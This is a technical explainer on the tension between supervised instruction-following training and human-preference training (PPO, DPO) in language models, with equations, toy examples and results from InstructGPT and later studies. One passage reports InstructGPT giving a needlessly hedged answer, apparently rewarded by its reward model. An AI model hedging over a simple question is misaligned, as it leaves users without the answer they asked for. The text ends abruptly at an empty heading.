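# Conflict between instruction-following training and human-preference training in language models

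## The two training stages and what each one optimises

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting model is good at continuing documents but rather poor at answering people. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives a typical example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base model Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush and then continued with text about Jeb Bush, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had received further training, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

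Since OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022, that further training has usually had two stages. The first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model on requests paired with good answers, raising the probability of those answers. The preference stage then trains the same model to produce answers preferred by people or by a model of their judgments. Each stage has its own data and objective, but both change the same parameters, so the second can undo some of what the model learned in the first. Studies disagree about how often this happens and how much it matters, and some find damage in the opposite direction.

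### Imitating a good answer

A language model might be given the request "Summarise this post", followed by a Reddit post in which a 20-year-old man says he has his first ever date the next day. He and the girl will cycle to the beach, he is nervous and excited, and he asks for tips on what to bring and do. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) prints this post as an example from a dataset of 123,169 posts, each with a summary by its poster. In his own summary, the man mentions a first date after three years in a relationship, the beach and how terrified he is, and asks what to bring and do.

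The supervised stage treats that summary as the right answer and lowers this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the request with the post, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the labelled answer, $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ assigns. The sum equals the negative log probability of the whole answer. A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of 0.01.

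The supervised fine-tuning loss measures only how closely the model matches the demonstration. If the demonstrator wrote "terrified", two models that give that word the same probability get the same loss, even if one otherwise favours "scared" and the other "married". Stiennon and colleagues objected that the loss does not separate important errors, such as invented facts, from a harmless choice of synonym. They also noted that the model has to spread probability over all the demonstrations, including bad ones, and that it continues from its own tokens in use but from a person's in training. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, compared this with behaviour cloning in robotics and control, where a small error leads to a situation that no demonstration covered, and the next error is larger.

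In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found a gap between how well a model predicts demonstrations and how highly people rate its answers. Their supervised models were overfitting after one pass through the demonstrations, as measured by loss on held-out demonstrations. They still trained for sixteen passes because the extra training improved human ratings. They also chose the final supervised model by its score from a reward model, so human preferences influenced the first stage before the second began.

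### Turning comparisons into a reward

Good demonstrations are expensive, and for tone or politeness there may be no single right answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) observe in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. So a labeller might compare a writer's own summary of a post with one from the supervised model and pick the better one.

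To turn such choices into numbers, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It rests on the assumption that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that only the difference between two scores decides how often people prefer one answer to the other:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

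The sign $\succ$ means "beats". Equal scores give each side a 50% chance of winning, a one-point lead gives the leader a 73% chance, and a three-point lead gives 95%.

A reward model is a language model, usually a copy of the supervised one, with parameters $\phi$ and a last layer that outputs a single score $r_\phi(x,y)$ instead of token probabilities. Training lowers $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$ over the comparisons, where $y_w$ is the answer the labeller preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected. Adding ten points to every score would leave this loss unchanged, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores. Both OpenAI teams shifted the scores so that the human demonstrations averaged zero.

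Human-preference training optimises for a noisy target. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models trained on four groups of labellers correctly predicted a fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time.

### Raising the reward: PPO and DPO

With a score for any answer in hand, developers can use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and training reinforces what scored well. The objective is

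$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The symbol $\pi_\theta$ denotes the model in training. It is the same model as $p_\theta$, written with the letter more common in this branch of the field. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over prompts $x$ from a set $\mathcal{D}$ and over answers $y$ that the model samples. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the supervised model. The last term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)]$ over the model's own answers, and $\beta$ sets its weight. For an answer ten times more likely under the new model than under the reference, the penalty is $2.3\beta$.

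Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains the model in rounds. The model answers a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores each finished answer. The algorithm then subtracts the KL penalty and adjusts the parameters to make answers that did better than expected more likely. A clipping rule keeps each step small. Lambert stressed that the supervised loss used for imitation is computed token by token, while the reward applies to the whole response. Lambert also stressed that preference training teaches the model which kinds of answer to avoid, which demonstrations cannot do.

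Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model was trained on. They did not list preserving what the model learned in the supervised stage, although a model that stays near the reference will presumably keep much of it. The penalty also measures departures only on the prompts in $\mathcal{D}$, so it does not directly limit changes on other prompts.

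After this training, their 6.7-billion-parameter model summarised the man's post by mentioning his first ever date, a cycle ride to the beach, his wish for tips and his nerves, ending with "Thanks!" as the post had. The supervised model of the same size left out the cycling and the nerves. A single example is weak evidence, and the team chose this one for its shortness, but it is consistent with their labellers' ratings, which improved most for coverage of a post's important points.

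Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the reward model and the sampling. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that the penalised objective above has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In words: take the probability that the reference model gives each answer, multiply it by a factor that grows with the reward, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. (An answer that the reference model would never give stays at zero, whatever its reward.) Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log[\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)] + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward quantity here is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference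 $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself. Let $s_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)]$ be the score that the model in training implies for an answer, positive where the model has become likelier than the reference to give it. The loss is then the reward model's loss with this score in place of the reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

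The average now runs over stored comparisons, and $\beta$ again sets how closely the model must stick to the reference. The two models start out identical, so every score is zero and every pair contributes 0.69 to the loss. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains on the rejected one, and pairs that the model ranks wrongly count for more. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, it can fall even when both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one drops faster.

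*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open model family, shows how differently the two losses use the same text. When the developers ran more supervised training on only the preferred answers from their comparison data, scores fell on every benchmark in the evaluation. DPO on the full pairs raised performance. The useful information seems to have been in the contrast between the preferred and rejected answers, which supervised training on the preferred answers doesn't use.

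### Where the answers come from

For InstructGPT, people wrote the demonstrations and ranked answers written by models. Later projects have given much of the human work to other models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes 125,000 of Olmo 3's comparison pairs that no one judged. A large model from the Qwen3 family wrote the "preferred" answer, a very small one wrote the "rejected" answer, and the developers relied on the difference in strength between the two models. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the report on a fully open Swiss model, describes using other models even for demonstrations.

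| Training step | Who writes the answers | What the step learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised stage, Ouyang and colleagues | Hired labellers (about 13,000 prompts) | The answers themselves |
| Reward model, Ouyang and colleagues | Mostly supervised models (33,000 prompts) | Labellers' rankings of four to nine answers |
| PPO, Ouyang and colleagues | The model in training (31,000 prompts) | Reward-model scores |
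| DPO as Rafailov and colleagues outlined it | The reference model | People's choice within each pair |
| Supervised data with checkable instructions, Xu and colleagues | Several open-weight models | Answers that passed both a program and a judge model |
| DPO for the smaller model, Xu and colleagues | The model in training | A judge model's scores |

The two stages differ in their loss functions. Instruction-following training raises the probability of a given answer, while human-preference training moves probability from worse answers to better ones. The stages can no longer be distinguished by saying that the first uses human-written answers and the second uses model-written ones.

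### Why imitation comes first

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce outputs that the model already produces at least occasionally. If a model that has only been pretrained is asked to summarise a post about the beach, it may well continue the post instead, leaving labellers with no useful summaries to rank. Lambert concluded more generally that preference training needs a strong starting point. The supervised stage teaches the question-and-answer format, and the preference stage then improves the quality of the answers. Ouyang and colleagues adopted this order of supervised training before preference training from earlier work on summarisation and applied it to requests of every kind.

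The preference stage takes its starting parameters and reference model from the supervised stage. In the original recipe, most of the answers that labellers compared also came from that stage. Because of this dependence, when Rafailov and colleagues had comparison data but no matching supervised model, they first trained one to imitate the preferred answers and then began DPO.

Neither the PPO objective above nor the DPO loss contains the demonstrations. Once the preference stage starts, the demonstrations influence the model only through its initial parameters and through $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If a departure from them raises the reward by more than it raises the KL penalty, no other term in the objective counteracts it.

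### Three meanings of "instruction following"

Researchers use this phrase for three different things, and much confusion about the trade-off comes from sliding between them.

"Instruction following" sometimes refers to a training stage. In *Hybrid Alignment Training for Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) call the supervised stage "instruction-following alignment" and the preference stage "human-preference alignment". In this usage, a conflict between the two is a conflict between their training losses, regardless of how either loss affects the model's behaviour.

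In everyday use, "instruction following" means doing what the user asked. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers record whether an answer failed to follow the correct instruction, as a yes-or-no question separate from its overall quality on a scale of one to seven. A person or a judge model has to read the answer to decide whether it complies. Xu and colleagues gave the example of a user who wants talk of table tennis to focus on one player's forehand serve, which many different answers could do.

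The narrowest meaning is constraint satisfaction, or meeting requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required format. Suppose the request had been "Summarise this post in one sentence". The man's own summary has two sentences, the supervised model's has two, and the preference-trained model's has four. A program that counts sentences would fail all three, even though each summarises the post, but it would pass "I like the beach", which doesn't.

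A claim that preference training harms instruction following could mean that the model drifts away from the demonstrations it was trained on, that it answers a different question from the one the user asked, or merely that it exceeds length limits. Evidence for one of these problems is weak evidence for the others.

### Automatic checks as a further stage

Recent pipelines add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a term Lambert and his co-workers coined in 2024 for their work on Tülu 3. The reward comes from automatic checks instead of a preference model. In Apertus 1.5, a program compares mathematical answers with the known solution, runs code against tests, and checks whether an answer meets the formal constraints in its prompt. Constraint satisfaction therefore has its own training signal, separate from demonstrations and preferences.

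Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 run this stage last, after supervised training and DPO. The Olmo developers also tested going straight from supervised training to the automatic checks, and it never beat the route through DPO. Their version of the stage drops the KL penalty, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), so the objective no longer penalises the model for moving away from an earlier one. The Olmo developers also released six experimental models that apply reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model, so a supervised start is not strictly necessary when a program supplies the reward.

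Xu and colleagues used a different order. After the supervised stage, they trained the model to satisfy automatic checkers, and only then trained it on preferences with DPO. They then trained the smaller of their two models on a published charter of values.

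## What it means for the two objectives to conflict

During the preference stage, a model can lose some of what it learned from the demonstrations. Researchers tend to call any such loss a conflict between the objectives, but the term covers at least five different problems. There may be no single model that does best on both objectives. The two losses may push the parameters in opposite directions. The preference stage may unnecessarily erase what the model learned earlier. The preference data or the reward model may incorrectly score answers that follow instructions lower. Two metrics may also give conflicting results for the same model. These problems need different evidence and mostly different remedies.

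### A true trade-off

Take the request "Summarise this post in one sentence" and a toy model that can give only two answers to it. With probability $p$ it gives a one-sentence summary, and otherwise it gives a three-sentence one. The demonstrations always have one sentence, but labellers pick the three-sentence summary in 70% of comparisons. If the reference model gives each answer half the time and $\beta = 1$, the average losses are

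$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log p, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -0.3\log p - 0.7\log(1-p)$$

The supervised loss is lowest at $p = 1$ and the DPO loss at $p = 0.3$, so no value of $p$ is best for both.

Raising $p$ from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers both the supervised loss, from 1.61 to 1.20, and the DPO loss, from 0.64 to 0.61. From $p = 0.3$ upwards, any further reduction in the supervised loss raises the DPO loss. A model in that range is Pareto-optimal, meaning that neither loss can be lowered without raising the other. Pareto optimality doesn't by itself imply a conflict, because a single model that minimised both losses would also be Pareto-optimal. A trade-off exists when there are many Pareto-optimal models with different scores, and someone has to choose among them.

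Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, express that choice as a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_\lambda = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

One way to judge a model is by how far its $\mathcal{L}_\lambda$ lies above the lowest value any model can reach. In the toy case, this gap is zero at $p = 1 - 0.7\lambda$, which is $p = 0.65$ when the objectives have equal weights. For a real language model, nobody knows the lowest reachable value, so the practical evidence comes from comparing models trained with different weights. If every model that does better on preferences does worse on demonstrations, and no other training method tried beats these models on both, a true trade-off is likely, though a better method could later show otherwise.

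### Opposing gradients

The gradient of a loss is the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest, and training steps the other way. Researchers compare two gradients $g_{\text{SFT}}$ and $g_{\text{pref}}$ by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos = \frac{g_{\text{SFT}} \cdot g_{\text{pref}}}{\lVert g_{\text{SFT}}\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{pref}}\rVert}$$

A cosine near 1 means that the two objectives push the parameters in nearly the same direction, and a cosine near −1 means that they push in nearly opposite directions. A small gradient descent step of size $\eta$ on the preference loss changes the supervised loss by about $-\eta\, g_{\text{SFT}} \cdot g_{\text{pref}}$, so the supervised loss rises if the cosine is negative and hardly changes if it is near zero.

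In the toy model, whether the gradients conflict depends on $p$. At $p = 0.2$ both losses push $p$ up, while at $p = 0.5$ the supervised loss pushes it up and the DPO loss pushes it down. Gradient conflict can therefore change during training. It also doesn't prove that the objectives are incompatible, because in a model with many parameters, two losses can share a minimum and still have opposing gradients at points on the way to it. The approximation holds only for small steps, so damage can build up over a long run even if the gradients stay at right angles.

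Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, measured the angle between the current gradient and the gradient of the earlier objective on a fixed batch of examples. The angles were close to 90 degrees in all eight runs, although the model lost part of its earlier preferences in several. Each run applied two rounds of DPO to an instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter model, training only about 1% as many parameters as the model has. Because both rounds were preference training, the results apply only by analogy to a supervised stage followed by a preference stage.

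### Avoidable forgetting

Now suppose that none of the requests in the preference data set a length limit, and that labellers mostly prefer the longer answers. A model could do well on both datasets by keeping to a limit when the user sets one and writing at length otherwise. Preference training may instead make every answer longer, because the same parameters produce both kinds of answer and the preference data contain no examples that would correct the error.

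Fernando and colleagues illustrated this with a toy problem. One region of the parameter space was good for both losses, but training on the DPO loss and then on the supervised loss moved the parameters back and forth between the two separate optima without settling in that region. They also proved that, for some data, longer training doesn't close the gap. They argued that the KL penalty cannot prevent such forgetting because the two datasets have different prompts.

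Both avoidable forgetting and a true trade-off can lower a score between the end of one training stage and the end of the next, so the drop alone doesn't show that the loss was avoidable. Researchers can show that it was by producing a second model, perhaps one trained on both datasets together, that keeps the old score and matches the new gain. Failing to produce such a model leaves the question open.

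### A reward that penalises obedience

Training can discourage a model from following instructions even when labellers value instruction-following and say so when asked. For example, a labeller comparing two long answers may overlook a word limit, or a reward model may have learned from other requests that labellers usually prefer longer answers.

Ouyang and colleagues suspected a fault of this general kind in InstructGPT. They asked their largest model what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. It answered that there was no way to predict this accurately, listed factors such as the cannonball's density, and mentioned only at the end that the pumpkin might be obliterated. The researchers had told labellers to reward "epistemic humility". They thought the labellers may therefore have favoured hedged answers and the reward model had picked this up, but they did not test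 this explanation.

A test would use pairs of answers that differ only in whether they follow the request. If labellers who check each requirement prefer the answer that follows the request, but the reward model scores the other one higher, the reward is wrong. Fixing it requires better comparisons or a better reward model. Giving the supervised loss more weight might hide the error, but preference training would still reward the wrong answers.

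### Metrics that disagree

A model can also improve on one metric and get worse on another, so whether the objectives appear to conflict may depend on which metric a researcher reports. Bhandari and colleagues used two measures for each preference objective. The margin is the average amount by which training widened the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, compared with the original model. The accuracy is the share of pairs for which the gap widened at all, and the original model scores 50%.

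Bhandari and colleagues trained first for helpfulness and then for harmlessness on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate judgments of each. During the harmlessness training, the helpfulness margin rose from 0.62 to 1.23, while helpfulness accuracy fell from 67.3% to 57.4%. The average margin can rise while accuracy falls if a few pairs gain a lot and many lose a little, because one gain of 20 points outweighs nine losses of one point. They took the accuracy as the better evidence here and concluded that helpfulness had suffered.

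In the supervised stage of InstructGPT, loss on held-out demonstrations got worse as human ratings improved. Researchers can check whether an apparent conflict depends on the metric by evaluating the same model with a different one. If the verdict changes, they have to decide which metric measures what they care about before calling the result a conflict. That decision is partly a judgment about what users want, which more training runs won't settle.

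### Three cases

The two objectives conflict when, for example, a user asks for one sentence and a labeller prefers a response with three. Ouyang and colleagues give a similar case. A labeller wrote a prompt that defined "serendipity" and asked for a sentence using it. The demonstration was a single sentence about meeting people by chance, but InstructGPT wrote two sentences, a definition and then an example.

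If a labeller preferred the longer reply, whether the two objectives conflict would depend on the reason. The labeller may have missed the limit, in which case the comparison is a mistake that the reward model will learn from. Or the labeller may have seen the limit and judged that the extra sentence helps the user more than obedience does. Constraint satisfaction and response quality then conflict on this prompt, and no training method can maximize both. The written guidance for InstructGPT's final evaluations was compatible with either view. Labellers were to count "answering the question they meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it" as helpful, and also to value answers that were not overly long. Asking labellers for a separate yes-or-no rating of obedience, as Ouyang and colleagues did, makes it possible to tell an oversight from a considered preference.

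The two objectives can conflict when their datasets label similar prompts differently. The demonstrations might answer "Summarise this post" with one sentence while the comparisons favour a paragraph. If the prompts are identical, nothing in the input indicates which kind of answer to give, so the model has to trade one objective off against the other. But if the wording or a system message (standing instructions placed before the conversation) marks the difference, one model can learn both behaviours, and losing either would be avoidable forgetting.

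The first step is therefore to check how many prompts the datasets share and whether any shared pair has its labels reversed. Bhandari and colleagues checked the helpful and harmless parts of HH-RLHF, a collection of human comparisons of assistant replies. Only 0.86% of prompts overlapped, and they found no reversed labels. Yet when they trained for harmlessness after helpfulness, helpfulness accuracy fell from 66.1% to 55.4%. Directly contradictory labels can hardly explain that fall. However, this check could miss paraphrased prompts, and without a model that maintains both helpfulness and harmlessness accuracy, it is unclear whether the fall was avoidable.

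In the same study, a preference stage improved both objectives when it used pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of model answers rated on several qualities. After DPO on the instruction-following pairs, the model's accuracy was 85.1% on those pairs and 84.3% on the honesty pairs, which it had not yet trained on. Further DPO on the honesty pairs raised these figures to 87.8% and 86.0%. Training in the reverse order also raised both.

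These measures showed no forgetting, but a trade-off could still appear with further training. In the toy model, going from $p = 0.2$ to $p = 0.3$ also improves both losses, and the trade-off begins immediately after that. A joint improvement shows that the starting model was not Pareto-optimal, but not how much further both objectives can improve together. The experiment also defined "instruction following" by a set of preference pairs and had no stage that trained the model to imitate demonstrations.

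### What InstructGPT found

The InstructGPT paper is the usual historical reference for a conflict between the stages, so it matters what Ouyang and colleagues compared. They fine-tuned GPT-3 in three sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, and in three ways. Besides the supervised models and the PPO models, they trained a third kind, PPO-ptx, which added one term to the PPO objective:

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

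Here $z$ is ordinary text from GPT-3's original training data, and the new term rewards the model for still predicting such text well. The team set the KL weight $\beta$ to 0.02 and $\gamma$ to 27.8. They used eight times as many pretraining examples as reinforcement-learning episodes, which doubled the training time. "InstructGPT" normally refers to these PPO-ptx models.

Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the supervised model of the same size 73% of the time, and to GPT-3 85% of the time. The pretraining term made little difference to their preferences. They also recorded that the PPO models obeyed explicit constraints, such as a two-paragraph limit, more often than GPT-3 did, and failed to attempt the right task less often.

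Preference training probably helped InstructGPT follow instructions in the everyday sense of doing what the user asked, since labellers who were told to judge helpfulness by the user's intention favoured the preference-trained model over the supervised one. The evidence is weaker for explicit constraints. The reported improvement is over GPT-3, which had neither supervised fine-tuning nor preference training, so much of it could come from the demonstrations used in fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues also reported that InstructGPT got worse when a prompt combined several constraints, as in a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France, or when it fixed the number of sentences. These findings describe the finished model and don't show that preference training caused the weaknesses or otherwise made the model less obedient.

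### The alignment tax

The damage the team reported was on public benchmarks. They called it an "alignment tax" because their alignment procedure lowered performance on tasks that people may care about. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2, questions about a passage (F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
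| DROP, reasoning over a passage, often with numbers (F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a text continues (% correct) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| French-to-English translation (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

F1 measures the overlap in words between an answer and the reference answer, and BLEU measures the overlap in short phrases between a translation and a reference translation.

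On SQuAD and translation, most of the drop appears with PPO. On DROP and HellaSwag, most of it is already present in the supervised model, so the preference stage is not the only source of the tax. Even this comparison is rough, because the table does not show the same model before and after PPO. The supervised models in the table were trained for sixteen passes through the demonstrations, whereas the PPO models started from separate supervised models trained for only two passes, with 10% pretraining text mixed in.

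Some of the tax may come from how answers are scored. For a DROP question about which age group had the second most people, the reference answer is "25 to 44". A model that replied "The age group with the second most people was 25 to 44" would be right, but only three of its twelve words match, for an F1 of about 0.4. When the prompt included worked examples, which show the expected format, the supervised model scored 35.9 on DROP and GPT-3 scored 35.3. The PPO model still scored only 27.8, so format is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But on RTE, a test of whether one statement follows from another, accuracy rose from 56% for GPT-3 to 70% for the PPO model.

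Adding pretraining text to PPO training, a method called PPO-ptx, reversed much of the loss in benchmark scores. PPO-ptx passed GPT-3 on HellaSwag and recovered most of the loss on translation, but very little on DROP when the prompt contained no examples. A stronger KL penalty did not work as well. On the smallest model, the team raised the penalty coefficient $\beta$ to 2.0, a hundred times the usual value, with GPT-3 as the reference model. The reward fell sharply, and the benchmark scores still did not fully recover.

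### Why the tax is not the conflict

Wang and colleagues named the conflict in their 2024 paper on alternating between the two kinds of training. They write that the stages' different objectives can produce an "optimization conflict", and that Ouyang and colleagues had described the same phenomenon as the alignment tax. Elsewhere they describe the conflict as new preference examples clashing with what the model learned from demonstrations, which is closer to forgetting.

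The alignment tax is a loss relative to the pretrained model, in abilities such as reading comprehension that came from pretraining. A conflict between the training stages is a loss relative to the supervised model, either in how well the model fits the demonstrations or in the obedience they taught. The two losses therefore need different remedies. PPO-ptx adds ordinary pretraining text but no demonstrations, so it does not directly protect what the supervised stage taught. That would require a term for the demonstrations, like the supervised part of $\mathcal{L}_\lambda$.

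A model can get worse at following instructions without losing other abilities, and it can lose other abilities without getting worse at following instructions. For example, it may translate French as well as before but write three sentences when the user asked for one. InstructGPT trained without the pretraining term came close to the reverse, since labellers preferred its answers even though its translation got worse. Finding a conflict between the two objectives there would require comparing the supervised model before and after PPO, both on held-out demonstrations and on prompts with explicit constraints.

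## The proof that training in sequence can leave a gap

A preference stage can damage what a model learned earlier. Fernando and colleagues, in a paper that first appeared in October 2024, argued that some of this damage comes from training in sequence itself, and not just from bad settings that a longer or better-tuned run might fix. They proved that for some data, a model trained on one objective and then the other stays a fixed distance from the best compromise, however long the two stages last. They also proved that switching at random between the objectives can bring the model as close to that compromise as one likes. Both proofs concern a model far simpler than any real language model, so whether the results apply to real ones depends on what the simplification leaves out.

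### The optimality gap

The best compromise is the lowest point of the weighted loss $\mathcal{L}_\lambda$, and a model's height above that point is its optimality gap:

$$G_\lambda(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_\lambda(\theta) - \min_{\theta'} \mathcal{L}_\lambda(\theta')$$

A model with a gap of zero may still do badly on both objectives, if the data allow nothing better.

In the simplified model, every possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a fixed list of numbers $\phi_{y,x}$, its features. The parameters only decide how much each feature counts:

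$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{\theta\cdot\phi_{y,x}}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\theta\cdot\phi_{y',x}}}$$

A real language model learns its features and keeps changing them during fine-tuning. Fixing them makes the DPO loss easy to handle, because the sums in the denominators cancel when one compares two answers to the same prompt:

$$s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l) = \beta\,(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})\cdot(\phi_{y_w,x}-\phi_{y_l,x})$$

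The difference in scores is now linear in $\theta$, so the DPO loss is convex, which means that training can't get stuck in a local minimum above the lowest value. The supervised loss is also convex, as is any weighted average of the two. If the features are bounded, the gradients are too.

### Two theorems

One example is enough to prove the negative result. Fernando and colleagues used a one-parameter model and two prompts, each with two possible answers. One prompt has a preferred and a rejected answer, and the other has a demonstration. They chose the features so that DPO pushes the parameter down and supervised training pushes it up. Training starts at $\theta = 0$ and, in their version, DPO comes first.

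DPO's push weakens once the parameter falls below −10, while the supervised push stays close to full strength until the parameter is back near 0. Given the same large number of steps, supervised training therefore moves the parameter up at least as far as DPO moved it down, so it finishes at 0 or above. At any such value, the equal-weight gap is more than 0.25. Adding steps to both stages doesn't close the gap, because DPO moves the parameter further down and supervised training then brings it all the way back.

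The positive result holds for any data in the simplified model. Before each step, the algorithm picks DPO with probability $\lambda$ and the supervised loss otherwise, then takes a gradient step on whichever it picked. Each step serves one objective, but the average step points exactly where a step on $\mathcal{L}_\lambda$ would. Random switching is thus ordinary stochastic gradient descent on the weighted loss, and standard results about convex functions apply. With $T$ steps of size $\alpha_0/\sqrt{T}$, the expected gap at the end is at most

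$$\frac{\lVert\theta_1-\theta^*\rVert^2}{2\alpha_0\sqrt{T}} + \frac{\big(2+\log(T-1)\big)M^2\alpha_0}{2\sqrt{T}}$$

where $\theta_1$ is the starting point, $\theta^*$ is the best compromise and $M$ limits the size of the gradients. (The paper prints $\alpha_0$ in the numerator of the first term, but the preceding lines of the proof put it in the denominator. The rate is the same.) The bound shrinks like $\log T/\sqrt{T}$, which is 0.092 at ten thousand steps and 0.014 at a million.

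### One parameter, in the usual order

Developers normally run the supervised stage first, and the example is easy to rearrange that way. The version below uses the features from Fernando and colleagues, but its order and recalculated figures are not in their paper.

Suppose that the parameter $\theta$ is a taste for brevity. One prompt is "Summarise this post in one sentence", and its demonstration is a single sentence. The other is "Summarise this post", and labellers prefer a paragraph to a sentence. A higher $\theta$ makes the single sentence likelier on both prompts. The supervised loss is

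$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = \log\big(1+e^{-\theta/2}\big)$$

It keeps falling as $\theta$ rises, and the developers stop at $\theta = 10$. That model becomes the reference, and with $\beta = 1$ the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = \log\big(1+e^{(\theta-10)/2}\big)$$

It keeps falling as $\theta$ falls. The two curves mirror each other around $\theta = 5$, so their equal-weight average is lowest there.

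| $\theta$ | Supervised loss | DPO loss | Average | One sentence when asked for one | Paragraph when no limit is set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (supervised stage ends) | 0.007 | 0.693 | 0.35 | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| 5 (joint optimum) | 0.079 | 0.079 | 0.08 | 92.4% | 7.6% |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.007 | 0.35 | 50% | 50% |
| −10 (DPO runs on) | 5.007 | 0.00005 | 2.50 | 0.7% | 99.3% |

DPO helps at first. As $\theta$ drops from 10 to 5, the average loss falls from 0.35 to 0.08, while the supervised loss on the demonstrations rises only a little. After that, the supervised loss rises faster than the DPO loss falls, and at $\theta = -10$ the average is 2.50, far worse than before the preference stage began.

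The result depends heavily on the number of steps. With a step size of 1, supervised training takes about 608 steps to move the parameter from 0 to 10. DPO then takes about 54 steps to reach the joint optimum and about 608 to return to 0. DPO's distance from the reference grows by the same rule as the supervised model's distance from 0, so two stages with equal numbers of steps always return the parameter exactly to its starting value. DPO would take roughly 88,000 steps to reach −10.

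*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) distinguishes two ways a model can forget. The weight on the old behaviour may collapse to zero, or the old behaviour may survive in a shifted form. The drop from 99.3% to 0.7% resembles the collapse. A shift cannot occur in the example because each prompt has only two possible answers.

The last two columns of the table also raise a doubt about what the gap measures. At the joint optimum the DPO loss is as low as the supervised loss, yet the model writes the preferred paragraph only 7.6% of the time. The loss is low because DPO scores a model by its change from the reference, and 7.6% is eleven times the reference's 0.7%. The two percentages add up to 100 at every value of $\theta$, so the model can give more of one kind of answer only by giving less of the other. Someone who cared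 equally about the two percentages would have no reason to prefer $\theta = 5$, which is the "best compromise" only as measured by these two losses, to $\theta = 0$.

### What the negative result depends on

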